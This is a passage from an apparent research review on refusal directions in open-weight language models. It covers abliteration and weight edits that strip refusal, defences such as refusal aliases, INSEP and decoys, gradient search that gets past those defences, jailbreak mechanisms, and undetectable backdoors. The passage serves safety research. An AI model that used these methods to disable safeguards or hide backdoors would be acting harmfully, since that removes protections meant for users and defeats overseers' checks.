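The directions did change how the models refused. Adding the direction for questions that treat the model as a person led the model to stress that it isn't human. The direction for incomplete questions led it to briefly express confusion, and the safety directions led it to warn about harm or illegality.

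Joad and colleagues explain this pattern with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. They studied Gemma 2 and Llama 3, for which they had suitable autoencoders. For each kind of refusal, they selected features that were active more often when the model properly refused than when it properly answered. A small core of these features recurred across all eleven kinds, and a longer tail belonged to one or a few kinds. They could rebuild the original refusal directions closely from the selected features, with average cosine similarities of 0.85 to 0.97. If the directions are different mixtures of a shared core, it makes sense that they all control whether the model refuses but produce different styles of refusal.

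The tail matters more when someone removes a direction. After Joad and colleagues removed a direction estimated from safety refusals, the models still declined about 30 to 50 percent of the prompts in the four groups about missing abilities or missing information. These refusals have little to do with harm, so they are only weak evidence against premise 1. The refusals that remained after the removal of the mixed direction described in the previous section are stronger evidence against it, although some may have remained only because the estimate was imperfect.

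### Reasoning models and GPT-OSS-20B

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested the same basic method on four open-weight models from four developers and got different results. Removing one direction reduced refusal of harmful requests from 57.5 percent to zero in OLMo-3 and from 100 percent to zero in Qwen2.5, but only from 90 to 47.5 percent in Llama 3.1. Reblitz-Richardson edited the weights of a single layer, whereas Arditi and colleagues removed the direction throughout the model, so the Llama figure may understate how much refusal depends on one direction.

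The clearest exception is GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning (a chain of thought) before it answers. Reblitz-Richardson estimated three candidate directions and tested them on requests not used to estimate them. The direction from the end of the prompt reversed 4 percent of refusals, and the one from the end of the reasoning reversed none. The third, averaged over the whole reasoning, removed 88 percent of refusals, but only by making the output incoherent, so this doesn't count as control over refusal.

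This is good evidence that the usual estimate fails on GPT-OSS-20B, but weaker evidence that no single direction would work. All three candidate directions were averages, and both Joad and colleagues and Wollschläger and colleagues found that a direction's effect depends heavily on how one estimates it. The result also concerns only one model.

Reblitz-Richardson attributes it to a refusal mechanism that is spread across the written reasoning. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, provide some support from another reasoning model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama that DeepSeek had trained to reason. Steering its activations reversed 39 percent of refusals when they kept the original reasoning and 70 percent when they deleted it, so the reasoning reinforced the refusal. When they let the model write new reasoning while they steered it, the figure rose to 94 percent.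 After they stopped steering, the new reasoning alone preserved about half of this effect.

Part of a reasoning model's refusal mechanism can lie in text the model has already written, and counting directions at a single token would miss that part. But steering reversed nearly all refusals in the DeepSeek model once it could also influence the reasoning, so having a chain of thought doesn't by itself explain why GPT-OSS-20B was so resistant to steering.

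### Many directions, one control

Most of these results fit together if refusal is represented in many dimensions but can be controlled through close to one. The representation includes everything in the activations that varies with refusal, such as the reason for it, its style and the topic of the request, whereas control involves only what must change to alter the decision. The two differ widely in OLMo-3. Reblitz-Richardson traced which parts of the model write to its refusal direction and found that the top ten attention heads supplied 45 percent of attention's refusal-specific contribution. Reaching 80 percent took 67 heads, and the multi-layer perceptrons also added a substantial share. Although dozens of components write to this direction, removing that single direction reduced refusal to zero.

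The overall spread of the activations is a poor guide to control. Reblitz-Richardson measured it at the last token before the reply with the participation ratio,

*PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)*

where the *λ*'s are the variances of the activations along their principal axes, which are orthogonal. The ratio equals *n* when the variance is spread evenly over *n* axes. It was between about 8 and 15 in all four models. GPT-OSS-20B lay in the same range as OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5, although removing one direction had almost no effect on its refusals and eliminated theirs.

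A simple calculation shows how a cone of several dimensions could arise even if only one direction controlled refusal. Suppose that a model refuses when the component of its activation along a direction *w* exceeds a threshold, and that a harmful prompt shifts the activation by *s* along *w* and in no other direction. Removing a different direction *r* reduces the component along *w* from *s* to

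*s(1 − c²)*

where *c* is the cosine similarity between *r* and *w*. For *N* orthogonal directions, the values of *c²* add up to at most 1, so the least effective of them removes at most *1/N* of the signal. Each of five orthogonal directions could therefore stop the refusal, but only if the signal exceeded the threshold by less than a quarter. A larger cone would contain weaker directions, which is what Wollschläger and colleagues observed.

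In this simple model, removing several of the directions together would also work better than removing one, because their shares of the signal add up. That weakens the case Wollschläger and colleagues made for separate mechanisms, which they based on joint removal in Gemma 2. The calculation shows that a five-dimensional cone is compatible with a single mechanism, but not that real models, which are not linear, contain only one.

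Whether one direction controls refusal depends on the intervention as well as the model, so a claim that it does has to specify both. In another experiment on OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction from the activations at one layer instead of changing the weights. The refusal rate on 100 harmful requests rose from 62 to 78 percent. The model refused 33 requests that it had previously answered and answered 17 that it had previously refused, and its replies remained coherent. The direction clearly influenced the decision, but removing it did not stop the model from refusing.

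A limited form of Premise 1 is well supported. In many open-weight chat models, one well-chosen direction controls most refusals of openly harmful requests. The stronger claim that everything contributing to refusal fits into one or a few dimensions conflicts with the evidence on weights, attention heads and kinds of refusal. The argument for brittleness needs only the limited form, because an attacker can stop refusals without removing everything that represents them.

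### Models and sizes

The main studies cover the following models.

| Study | Model families | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2, Llama 3 | 1.8 to 72 billion |
| Wei and colleagues | Llama 2 | 7 and 13 billion |
| Wollschläger and colleagues | Gemma 2, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 | 1.5 to 14 billion |
| Joad and colleagues | Gemma 2, Llama 3, Qwen | 7 to 9 billion |
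| Reblitz-Richardson | OLMo-3, Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, GPT-OSS | 7 to 20 billion |
| Yang and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama | 8 billion |

All the results in the table for models with more than 20 billion parameters come from Arditi and colleagues (2024). The studies that found a more complicated structure used smaller models, so these experiments don't show whether a model with 70 billion parameters has larger cones or more redundancy. Joad and colleagues explicitly make no claim about models of that size, where they think richer internal circuitry might separate the directions they observed. None of the studies covers the proprietary models that most people use, because the methods require access to activations or weights.

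*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compares the newest open-weight models (Qwen3.8, Gemma 4, Olmo 3.1 and Mistral Small 3.2) with their predecessors and finds that refusal has not become uniformly harder to remove.

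## Whether selective refusal requires a findable representation of harmfulness

Premise 2 holds that a small safety mechanism is cheap to find. One argument for it doesn't depend on size:

1. A model that refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones must compute something that tells them apart.
2. Anyone who has the weights can read whatever the model computes.
3. Anyone who can read it can target it.

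If this argument works, spreading refusal over more directions won't hide it.

A model that refuses selectively must almost certainly compute some distinction between requests, but the distinction needn't be harmfulness. A model that refused every request containing certain words would also be selective. The claims about reading and targeting are more doubtful.

### Working back from the output

The easiest place to find the distinction is the output. A language model scores each possible next token by multiplying its final, rescaled activation *x* with a vector for that token. Suppose that refusals open with one token and answers with another, and that the vectors for these tokens are *u_R* and *u_A*. The difference between the two scores is

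*u_R·x − u_A·x = (u_R − u_A)·x*

The choice between the openings is therefore linear at this point, and anyone with the weights can compute the direction *u_R − u_A* by subtraction. Training can't hide this direction, because the model has to select tokens this way. But the direction controls only one token, and a model that can't open with one phrase may refuse with another.

At any layer before the model chooses whether to refuse, the activations must contain the information the choice depends on, because the remaining layers compute the choice from them. Those layers are one way of reading that information, and there may be no simpler way. An attacker cares about how early the distinction between harmful and harmless requests appears in a simple form, and how much work it takes to find.

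Anyone who can run the model can also get labelled examples by sorting requests into those it refuses and those it answers. According to *Bait-and-Recover* (Gao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), an automated attack on an unprotected model takes minutes on a single graphics processor, from estimating the direction to choosing an edit.

### Computed, but hard to read or not used

A model can compute a distinction without representing it linearly. Suppose that harmful prompts produce the readings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) equally often along two orthogonal directions, and that harmless prompts produce (1, −1) and (−1, 1) equally often. If the model refuses when the product of the two readings exceeds 0.5, it refuses every harmful prompt and no harmless one. Both groups average (0, 0), so the difference in means is zero, and no single direction separates them. But projecting out either of the two directions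 makes the product zero on every prompt, so the model never refuses. Removing a single direction can therefore disable a mechanism even when the usual estimate, the difference in means, fails to find that direction.

The distinction may also be spread over several token positions, including some in the model's own output. This may be why no candidate direction gave usable control over refusal in GPT-OSS-20B.

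Even if an attacker can find a distinction between harmful and harmless requests in a model's activations, refusal may not use it. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) tested three models in 18 languages and trained simple linear classifiers to tell harmful from harmless requests by their activations. It measured the classifiers by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. The AUC was at least 0.85 for all but the languages with the least training data, and it stayed high under some conditions in which the models mostly complied with harmful requests. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that the models often represented the harm, but too weakly along the refusal direction to trigger a refusal. Similarly, Wei and colleagues found that the attention heads that best distinguished harmful instructions were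 not the best ones for an attacker to remove.

### Separate directions for harmfulness and refusal

Models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so a direction estimated from ordinary examples could represent either harmfulness or refusal. To separate the two, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes a few fixed formatting tokens later.

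At the end of the instruction, the exceptions lay closer to other requests of the same harmfulness, but by the end of the prompt they lay closer to other requests that the model had treated the same way. The models seemed to encode harmfulness first and refusal a few tokens later. In Llama 2, the directions estimated at the two positions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't show that the directions do different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the models whether a request could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as an answer. For a harmless request, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

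Both the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction should be interpreted cautiously. In the comments on a post about *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader pointed out that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. One of the researchers agreed that the refusal direction may mostly elicit words with a refusing sense. When Reblitz-Richardson repeated the test with newer models, adding a harm direction reversed 33 percent of replies in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, but an apparent effect in Llama 3.1 disappeared in a stricter comparison with random directions of the same size.

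The harmfulness direction may also partly reflect wording. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) estimated a harm direction at the end of the instruction in 75 training runs. In 71 of them, the instruction's last token explained a prompt's position along that direction. A classifier based on this direction could look accurate on one set of prompts and fail on another with different endings.

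If the two representations are separate, an attacker can target refusal without changing how the model represents harmfulness. Zhao and colleagues found that some prompt attacks lower the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stays high, and that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changes how it represents harmfulness. A defender can use the harmfulness signal that remains. Zhao and colleagues' "Latent Guard" does this by classifying requests from the model's own activations at the end of the instruction. It correctly classified 75 percent of harmful requests that used persuasion to get past Qwen2, compared with 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model. But anyone running a downloaded model can leave such a guard out. *HARC* (2026) instead fine-tunes the model to couple its harmfulness and refusal directions, so that the protection is in the weights.

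### What refusal depends on

A model may know much more about right and wrong than its refusals make use of. Reblitz-Richardson tested this in OLMo-3 with 42 pairs of closely matched requests that called for opposite moral judgements. The experiment transplanted part of the activation for one request into the model's processing of the other, and measured the effect on two internal signals, one for refusal and one for moral judgement. The transplants covered the first *k* directions of a set representing moral content. For each signal, the result is the share

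*R(k) = effect of transplanting k moral directions / effect of transplanting everything*

| Moral directions transplanted (*k*) | Share for moral judgement | Share for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Adding moral directions kept increasing the effect on judgement, but the effect on refusal stopped growing after three. A single harm direction gave a share of 0.33 for refusal, more than all 16 moral directions combined. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on harm, and that about three-quarters of what drives it lies outside the moral directions. The contrast with judgement is uncertain, because with 42 pairs the confidence interval for the difference included zero.

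The pattern didn't hold in every model. In Llama 3.1, the moral directions gave a share of 0.85 for refusal and 0.79 for judgement, compared with 0.59 for the harm direction alone, so refusal seems to depend on much broader moral content in that model. The result for Qwen2.5 was indeterminate. The evidence for GPT-OSS-20B is only correlational. Within the written reasoning, its refusal direction was more similar to the harm direction (0.49) than to the rest of the moral content (0.13).

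OLMo-3's training history is consistent with refusal being a narrow addition. The model's moral directions were almost complete by the end of pretraining, but the base model's direction for harmful requests had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the refusal direction that post-training produced.

These differences affect how much a model's other abilities suffer when an attacker removes the direction they find. Ablating the refusal direction in OLMo-3 changed its score on moral judgements by only 0.02. In Llama 3.1, the most effective ablation reduced accuracy on such judgements from 0.75 to 0.60, a change well outside the range for ablating random directions. Tying refusal to more of a model's knowledge might therefore make removing it do more damage, even if attackers can still find the direction. Reblitz-Richardson leaves this question open, and the models differ in too many other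 ways for this comparison to settle it.

### Refusal aliases

Some recent defences try to hide the refusal signal instead of spreading it. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, edits the weights before release so that the model writes its refusal signal in a disguised form. The method first finds the main directions along which a matrix's outputs differ between harmful and harmless prompts. With one such direction *r* and a random vector *a*, the alias, the edit changes the matrix's output *y* to

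*y′ = y + (a − r)(r·y)*

If *y* contains 2*r*, the edited matrix replaces it with 2*a* and leaves the rest unchanged. Later parts of the model would then no longer respond to the signal correctly, so the method also adjusts the matrices that read the activations to keep their outputs close to the originals. The signal remains in the activations and is still linear, so the defence works only if the attacker's new estimate fails to recover enough of it.

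Truong tested the edit on two models and re-estimated the refusal direction after the edit. Refusal was measured with a score that is higher when a model refuses more. Removing the direction left Gemma 2 9B with a score of −16.0 without the defence and −1.3 with it, which is still negative, so the attack partly worked. Llama 3 8B scored 5.7 without the defence and 7.8 with it. The Llama result is weak evidence for the defence, because the attack left even the unprotected model with a clearly positive score, whereas Arditi and colleagues suppressed refusal in the same model.

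The edit also lowered Gemma's benchmark scores more than Llama's. Llama lost 0.35 percentage points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 1.4 points on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. Gemma, which needed a larger edit, lost 4.9 points on MMLU and 22.6 on GSM8K. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tried refusal aliases on Qwen2.5 7B. The attacked model gave few harmful answers, but only about 54 percent of its replies were coherent.

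### Making the two groups overlap

Brugere and colleagues propose a defence of their own, INSEP, which trains the model until harmful and harmless prompts overlap along the direction an attacker would estimate. For each prompt, let *p = r·x* be the component of the activation along the difference-in-means direction. Training reduces the separability

*d = (average harmful p − average harmless p)² / (variance of harmful p + variance of harmless p)*

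Dividing by the variances stops the model from lowering *d* merely by shrinking its activations. At each step, the method selects the harmful and harmless prompts that are easiest to tell apart, re-estimates *r* from them, and makes a low-rank update to the weights. Other terms in the objective train the model to keep refusing the prompts it refused before, to keep answering those it answered, and to refuse even when someone has supplied a compliant opening for its reply. Without these terms, the model could make the groups overlap by losing the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts altogether.

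In eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, the defence lowered the average harm score over five attacks from 0.499 to 0.083, on a scale from 0 to 1. In Qwen2.5 7B, the strongest attack produced a harm score of 0.171, compared with 0.847 without the defence. The model's MMLU score stayed at 78 percent, and over-refusal rose from 5.1 to 6.4 percent. The defence therefore reduced ordinary usefulness far less than the aliases did in Gemma.

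Brugere and colleagues also checked how much of the distinction remained in Llama 3.2 1B after they removed the difference-in-means direction and a "whitened" direction in turn. The whitened direction accounts for how the activations vary and correlate, so it separates the two groups as well as a linear method can.

| Model | Direction | AUC along the direction | Harm score after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
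| Unprotected | Difference in means | 0.997 | 0.540 |
| Unprotected | Whitened | 1.000 | 0.395 |
| INSEP | Difference in means | 0.488 | 0.032 |
| INSEP | Whitened | 0.999 | 0.036 |

After training, the usual direction distinguished the groups no better than chance. The whitened direction still separated them almost perfectly, but removing it hardly affected refusal. The whitened direction separates the groups even at the unprotected model's first layer, before any processing for refusal, so it probably reflects the content of the prompts. This is the best evidence that an attacker can detect harmful requests almost perfectly and still gain almost nothing by deleting the direction used to detect them.

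The overlap did not depend entirely on the attacker using familiar prompts. With a separate set of harmful prompts, the AUC along the estimated direction rose to 0.65, but the harm score after removing that direction was still only 0.033. Token position mattered more. The standard defence covers only the last token of the prompt, and an attacker who could choose among the last five positions, as well as among layers, reached a harm score of 0.328. Training on all five positions reduced this to 0.133 but took more than three times as many steps. Concealment at one position evidently gives only partial protection at others, and covering each further position requires more training.

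### Hiding from averages and hiding from search

An attacker can estimate the refusal direction again after the defence is in place. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, found that this defeated three linear defences, one of which rotated the refusal direction. Attack success rates were 68 to 92 percent, compared with 85.1 percent for the unprotected model. Linear changes preserve a difference between the averages, so a new estimate can still find the signal after it has moved.

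Their own defence adds strong false signals called decoys, so that the attacker removes a decoy and leaves refusal intact. Random decoys lowered the attack's success rate only to 72.3 percent, but decoys optimised to dominate the attacker's estimate lowered it to 1.8 percent. Gao and colleagues corrupt the activations at one layer, where an attacker would measure them, and repair them at the next. In four models, this raised the refusal rate after the most successful edit from 16.25 to 71.75 percent. Their attacker tries many edits but always starts from a difference in means.

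Gradient-based search doesn't need that estimate. It starts with a trial direction, removes it, measures how likely the model still is to refuse, and computes which small change to the direction would make refusal less likely. Repeating this many times can find a direction that works even if the averages coincide. Wollschläger and colleagues found their refusal directions this way, so someone who has the weights could readily use the method, though the models in their study were unprotected.

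The invented mechanism with two readings shows why coinciding averages offer little protection against such a search. If the attacker removes a direction at angle *θ* to the first axis, the product of the readings on a harmful prompt falls from 1 to

*−cos θ sin θ (cos θ − sin θ)²*

This is zero or negative for every angle from 0 to 90 degrees, so at least half of all directions in the plane stop every refusal, even though the difference in means is zero. In a space of thousands of dimensions, random guesses would rarely come close to the right plane, but the gradient would usually still show which way to turn.

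It is unknown whether real defences fail in the same way. Brugere and colleagues did not test an attacker who optimises a direction on the defended model, and they describe INSEP as making attacks that depend on estimation harder. Truong tested one attack and lists iterative search among the untested threats. Two results suggest that these defences have weaknesses. The attack that most often did best against INSEP removed several local directions, which INSEP's training objective doesn't cover. After 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning, an attack that requires no refusal direction, the protected Llama 3.2 1B had a harm score of 0.717, almost the same as the unprotected model's 0.727.

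To withstand gradient-based search, a defence would have to keep refusal working whichever direction an attacker removed, or make the search too hard to carry out. The first depends on how refusal operates, so it requires more than hiding a signal. The second would count as hiding, and cryptography offers some reason to think it is possible.

### Behaviour that no efficient inspection can detect

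In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that a trained model can contain a conditional behaviour that no efficient inspection can reveal. They consider a dishonest company that trains a classifier for a client, for example to approve or reject loans, and plants a backdoor in it. Anyone with a secret key can then alter any input slightly to change the classifier's answer. The classifier appears normal to anyone without the key.

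One construction works for any model and uses digital signatures, the cryptographic method for proving who wrote a message. In outline, the altered model checks each input for a valid signature and changes its answer if it finds one. Someone who can only submit inputs can't feasibly find one where the altered model's answer differs from the original's, because that would require forging a signature.

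Another construction remains undetectable even when someone can inspect all the weights and training data. The company runs the normal training algorithm on the normal data, but tampers with the random numbers it uses. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient method can distinguish the resulting network from one trained without tampering, provided that a certain mathematical problem is as hard as cryptographers believe. The proof covers one simple kind of network, and a similar result covers networks with a single hidden layer.

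These results show that someone with a model's weights cannot always read what the model computes. The information is in the weights, but extracting it may take more computation than anyone has. A developer could therefore, in principle, build a conditional behaviour into a model and publish the weights without revealing that behaviour.

A backdoor can stay hidden only if ordinary inputs almost never trigger it, since otherwise the client would notice the model misbehaving. Trained refusal, by contrast, has to respond to ordinary requests from people who have no key. An attacker can write as many of these requests as they like, see which ones the model refuses, and compare the activations.

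The proofs also concern a different task. They show that an inspector can't tell whether a backdoor exists, whereas someone attacking a chat model already knows that it refuses and only wants it to stop. It may be possible to disable a behaviour without locating it. Goldwasser and colleagues examine ways to neutralise backdoors without detecting them, such as adding random noise to the inputs, though this requires knowing roughly how large the hidden alterations are. They also show that the signature-based backdoor can survive further training by gradient descent.

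Finally, the backdoors were deliberately designed around a hard mathematical problem. Ordinary safety training isn't designed this way, and its objective doesn't reward making refusal hard to find. A defence with a cryptographic guarantee would have to hide how the model recognises harmful requests while letting anyone trigger a refusal, which these backdoors don't do.

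## Removing refusal by weight edits and by prompts

According to premise 3, an attacker can remove a safety mechanism and still have a useful model. Researchers can check this for weight edits by testing the edited model, but it isn't obvious that successful prompt attacks suppress the refusal direction at all.

### Why the removal can be permanent

A fixed change to the weights can do the same as directional ablation because each activation is a running total, to which every attention block and multi-layer perceptron adds its output. The component of a sum along a direction *r* is the sum of the components of its parts:

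*r·(a + b + c) = r·a + r·b + r·c*

If no part has a component along *r*, the total has none either. Once the matrices that add to the total can no longer produce such a component, each layer receives the same activations as under ablation, so the edited model gives the same replies as the ablated one.

Removing refusal by editing the weights produces an ordinary set of weights that anyone can copy and run. Arditi and colleagues put the cost for a model with 70 billion parameters at less than $5 of computing. The edit applies to every later request, so users don't need a separate attack for each one.

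### General ability after the edit

Arditi and colleagues found little change in general ability, apart from lower scores on TruthfulQA. On the other tests, only Qwen 7B and Yi 34B scored outside the original models' 99 percent confidence intervals.

*Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) repeated the check on newer models and also removed a random direction as a control. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 MMLU questions each model originally answered correctly and the change in percentage points after each removal.

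| Model | Original score | Change without the refusal direction | Change without a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.7 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 69.4 | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 64.8 | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.2 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 74.7 | −2.1 | +0.1 |

Only Qwen3 32B lost more than 0.2 points after the refusal direction was removed. With 1,000 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the test could easily miss a small loss.

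Removing refusal directions seems to damage reasoning models more. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) removed them from four such models, and scores on harmless reasoning tests typically fell by 5 to 30 percent of their original value. The removal also stopped refusals less reliably than in ordinary chat models, but it increased harmful answers in all four, including GPT-OSS-20B, for which Reblitz-Richardson had found no direction that gave usable control. Yamaguchi and colleagues estimated their directions differently, by comparing prompts that the models consistently refused with prompts that they consistently answered.

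Qwen3 8B appears in both studies. Its MMLU score didn't fall, but the test allowed only four tokens per answer, so it couldn't have detected damage to long reasoning. The two studies also removed different directions. Still, a stable MMLU score is weak evidence that a model is undamaged if its usefulness depends on long reasoning.

Some of the damage may come from how researchers remove the direction. In small early experiments for *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) saw performance drop significantly when they set the activations' component along the direction to zero. They suspect that harmless prompts normally produce some component along it too, so activations with none are unlike those in training.

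Premise 3 therefore holds well for ordinary chat models under this kind of edit, but less well for reasoning models, because the attacker loses a noticeable part of what makes them useful. Newer releases are not consistently harder to edit. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* compared five pairs of older and newer models in November 2026 and found that the outcome depended on the pair, the method and the budget.

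### Complying and complying competently

Tests on harmless questions don't show how well a model answers the harmful ones after it stops refusing. Grading dangerous answers takes expertise, and researchers rarely know how well the model would have answered without any safety training. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got round both problems by making models refuse harmless questions in biology and mathematics, for which they had the correct answers. They then attacked the models and graded the replies. Their measure is

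*tax = (original accuracy − accuracy under attack) / original accuracy*

Original accuracy is the model's score before it learned to refuse these questions, and accuracy under attack is its score on only the questions it answered during the attack. If a model originally got 90 percent right and 45 percent right under attack, the tax would be 0.5.

Attacks that were about equally good at getting models to answer reduced accuracy by very different amounts. Some barely reduced it, while attacks that heavily reworked the prompt reduced it by up to 92 percent. Since the best attacks preserved nearly all of the original accuracy, the models still had the ability, and the other attacks must have interfered with its use.

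Nikolić and colleagues tested prompts and fine-tuning but not directional ablation, so their results don't show how large the tax is for weight edits. A weight edit leaves the wording of the request unchanged, which removes one likely source of the tax. Removing refusal also doesn't give a model abilities it lacks. In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) found that when code models no longer refused a task, their size still limited how well they succeeded at it.

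### The claim that prompts suppress the same direction

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Jailbreaks range from invented stories to strings of apparent nonsense, but several researchers have proposed that many of them lower the activation along the refusal direction, much as ablation does.

Arditi and colleagues examined one such nonsense string in a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters. They ran 128 harmful requests alone, with the string added, and with a random string of the same length added. Activation along the refusal direction stayed high with the random string, but fell to about the level of harmless requests with the adversarial one. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the direction also shifted their attention from the request to the added text, which suggests how the adversarial string lowered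 the activation. They tested only one string in one small model and call the analysis preliminary.

Yu and colleagues tested the idea with four attack methods on three models. For the prompts where an attack succeeded, they computed the average shift

*s = average activation on attacked prompts − average activation on the original prompts*

and compared it with the direction opposite to refusal, −*r*. In all but the earliest layers, the two were far more similar than chance would explain. They then ran the successful attacks again while holding the component along *r* at its average for the original harmful requests. All four attacks became much less effective, and the replies did not get worse in quality. They conclude that removing this component is a general mechanism of jailbreaks, and they built a defence on it, ReFAT, which trains a model to refuse while the direction is missing.

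Coalson and Hong tested six attack types, including the four that Yu and colleagues used. They measured the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the activations on 200 harmful prompts, averaged over layers. All six attacks lowered this similarity in most cases, by up to 83 percent.

### Whether suppression causes the success

An 83 percent fall in cosine similarity needn't mean the component along *r* fell by 83 percent, because the similarity also falls when the activation grows longer. Suppose a plain request produces an activation of length 15 with a component of 12 along *r*, a similarity of 0.8. If putting the request inside a long story increases the length to 30 but leaves the component at 12, the similarity drops to 0.4. Models rescale activations before each layer processes them, so this dilution could also weaken refusal. But unlike ablation, it would leave the original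 component at full size.

The timing of the measurement is also a problem. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the very end of the prompt cluster by whether the model is about to refuse. Since a successful jailbreak is one the model doesn't refuse, we would expect a low refusal signal at that point whatever caused the model to comply.

A weaker signal isn't always enough for success, either. In the unprotected Llama 3 8B, the six attacks of Coalson and Hong succeeded between 0 and 23 percent of the time, although attacks of all six types generally lowered the activation. A better comparison comes from Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, and put both into the same roleplay prompts. If *v* is the average difference between harmful and harmless activations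 without roleplay, and *w* is the difference with it, their score is

*(w·v) / |v|²*

A score of 1 means that the original difference is as strong as before, and 0 means that it has vanished along its original direction. In three models, late in the network, the results were:

| Position | Roleplay ended the refusal | The model still refused |
|---|---|---|
| Within the request | 0.75 to 0.80 | – |
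| Just before the answer | 0.09 to 0.14 | 0.26 to 0.30 |

The models could therefore lose about 70 percent of the difference measured just before the answer and still refuse. Successful roleplay reduced it further, which is consistent with a threshold below 0.3. The high scores within the request are less informative because the request still contains the harmful words. Roleplay may not account for the whole change, because the roleplay prompts for every model except Gemma also omitted a standard system message, but Gemma showed the same pattern.

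The restoration experiment of Yu and colleagues is stronger evidence, because they changed the component and saw the behaviour change. It shows that a normal level of activation along *r* is enough to bring refusal back. But adding the refusal direction also makes models refuse harmless requests, so restoring it might override whatever had made the attack work. Chowdhury and colleagues checked for this with their harmless requests. Reversing the average internal effect of one part of the roleplay increased refusal of harmful requests in all four of their models, but it also increased refusal of the harmless counterparts, by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. In these two models, at least, the intervention mostly increased refusal in general, without restoring the distinction between harmful and harmless requests that the roleplay had weakened.

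### Prompts that don't register as harmful

A model may also comply because it never represents the request as harmful. *HARC* measured the harmfulness and refusal signals separately for three successful attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, at a late layer where the two directions are nearly orthogonal.

| Attack | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the model a persona | Active | Suppressed |
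| Rewording the request | Suppressed | Active |
| Disguising the request as code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

The persona attack fits the claim about the refusal direction. The code attack fits it only loosely, because the refusal signal may stay low simply when the model detects nothing to refuse. The rewording attack contradicts the claim, because the refusal signal was active before the reply began and the model still complied.

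Coalson and Hong, like Yu and colleagues, tested the same rewording method and found less activation along the refusal direction. This result may depend on where they measured. Coalson and Hong averaged over layers, and *HARC* shows that the harmfulness and refusal directions overlap strongly in the middle of the network. Yu and colleagues took their direction at the last token of the user's turn, close to where Zhao and colleagues found that activations group by harmfulness. With either measurement, a weaker harmfulness signal could appear as less activation along the refusal direction.

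The harmfulness signal returned once the models were writing their replies, but apparently too late to make them refuse. It was strong for the persona and rewording attacks and moderate for the code attack.

If every jailbreak worked through one direction, a classifier trained to predict the success of some attacks should also work on others. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) tested this by training classifiers on five models' activations at the end of each prompt, using 10,800 attempts that applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests. For attack types included in training, the classifiers predicted success with at least 70 percent accuracy, and with more than 80 percent in three of the models. For a type left out of training, the average accuracy was typically below 70 percent and often worse than guessing. This suggests that different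 attacks rely on different features, but it doesn't rule out a common one, because a classifier can rely on the typical wording of the attacks in its training data and miss a signal that they share with other attacks.

Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, doubt that any single explanation covers all jailbreaks. Their method takes one successful jailbreak and resets features at individual tokens to the values they have for the same request without the jailbreak, until the model refuses again. The method chose these changes separately for each prompt and needed six on average in a Llama model. In early layers, the most important changes were at the tokens of the request itself. In later layers, they were at punctuation and the formatting tokens after the request. The changes might still all feed into one refusal direction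 later in the model, so jailbreaks with many different causes could share a last step.

### How far one subspace explains both channels

A weight edit removes the refusal direction, which largely explains why the edit works in ordinary chat models. It matters little what led the model to refuse. Many prompt attacks also seem to affect this direction, but as one step on the way to compliance. Some leave the request recognisably harmful but weaken the link between detecting harm and refusing, which resembles a partial ablation. Others prevent the model from detecting the harm, so the refusal mechanism may be intact but receive no input. Spreading refusal over more directions would help against these prompts only if the added directions responded to other signs of harm.

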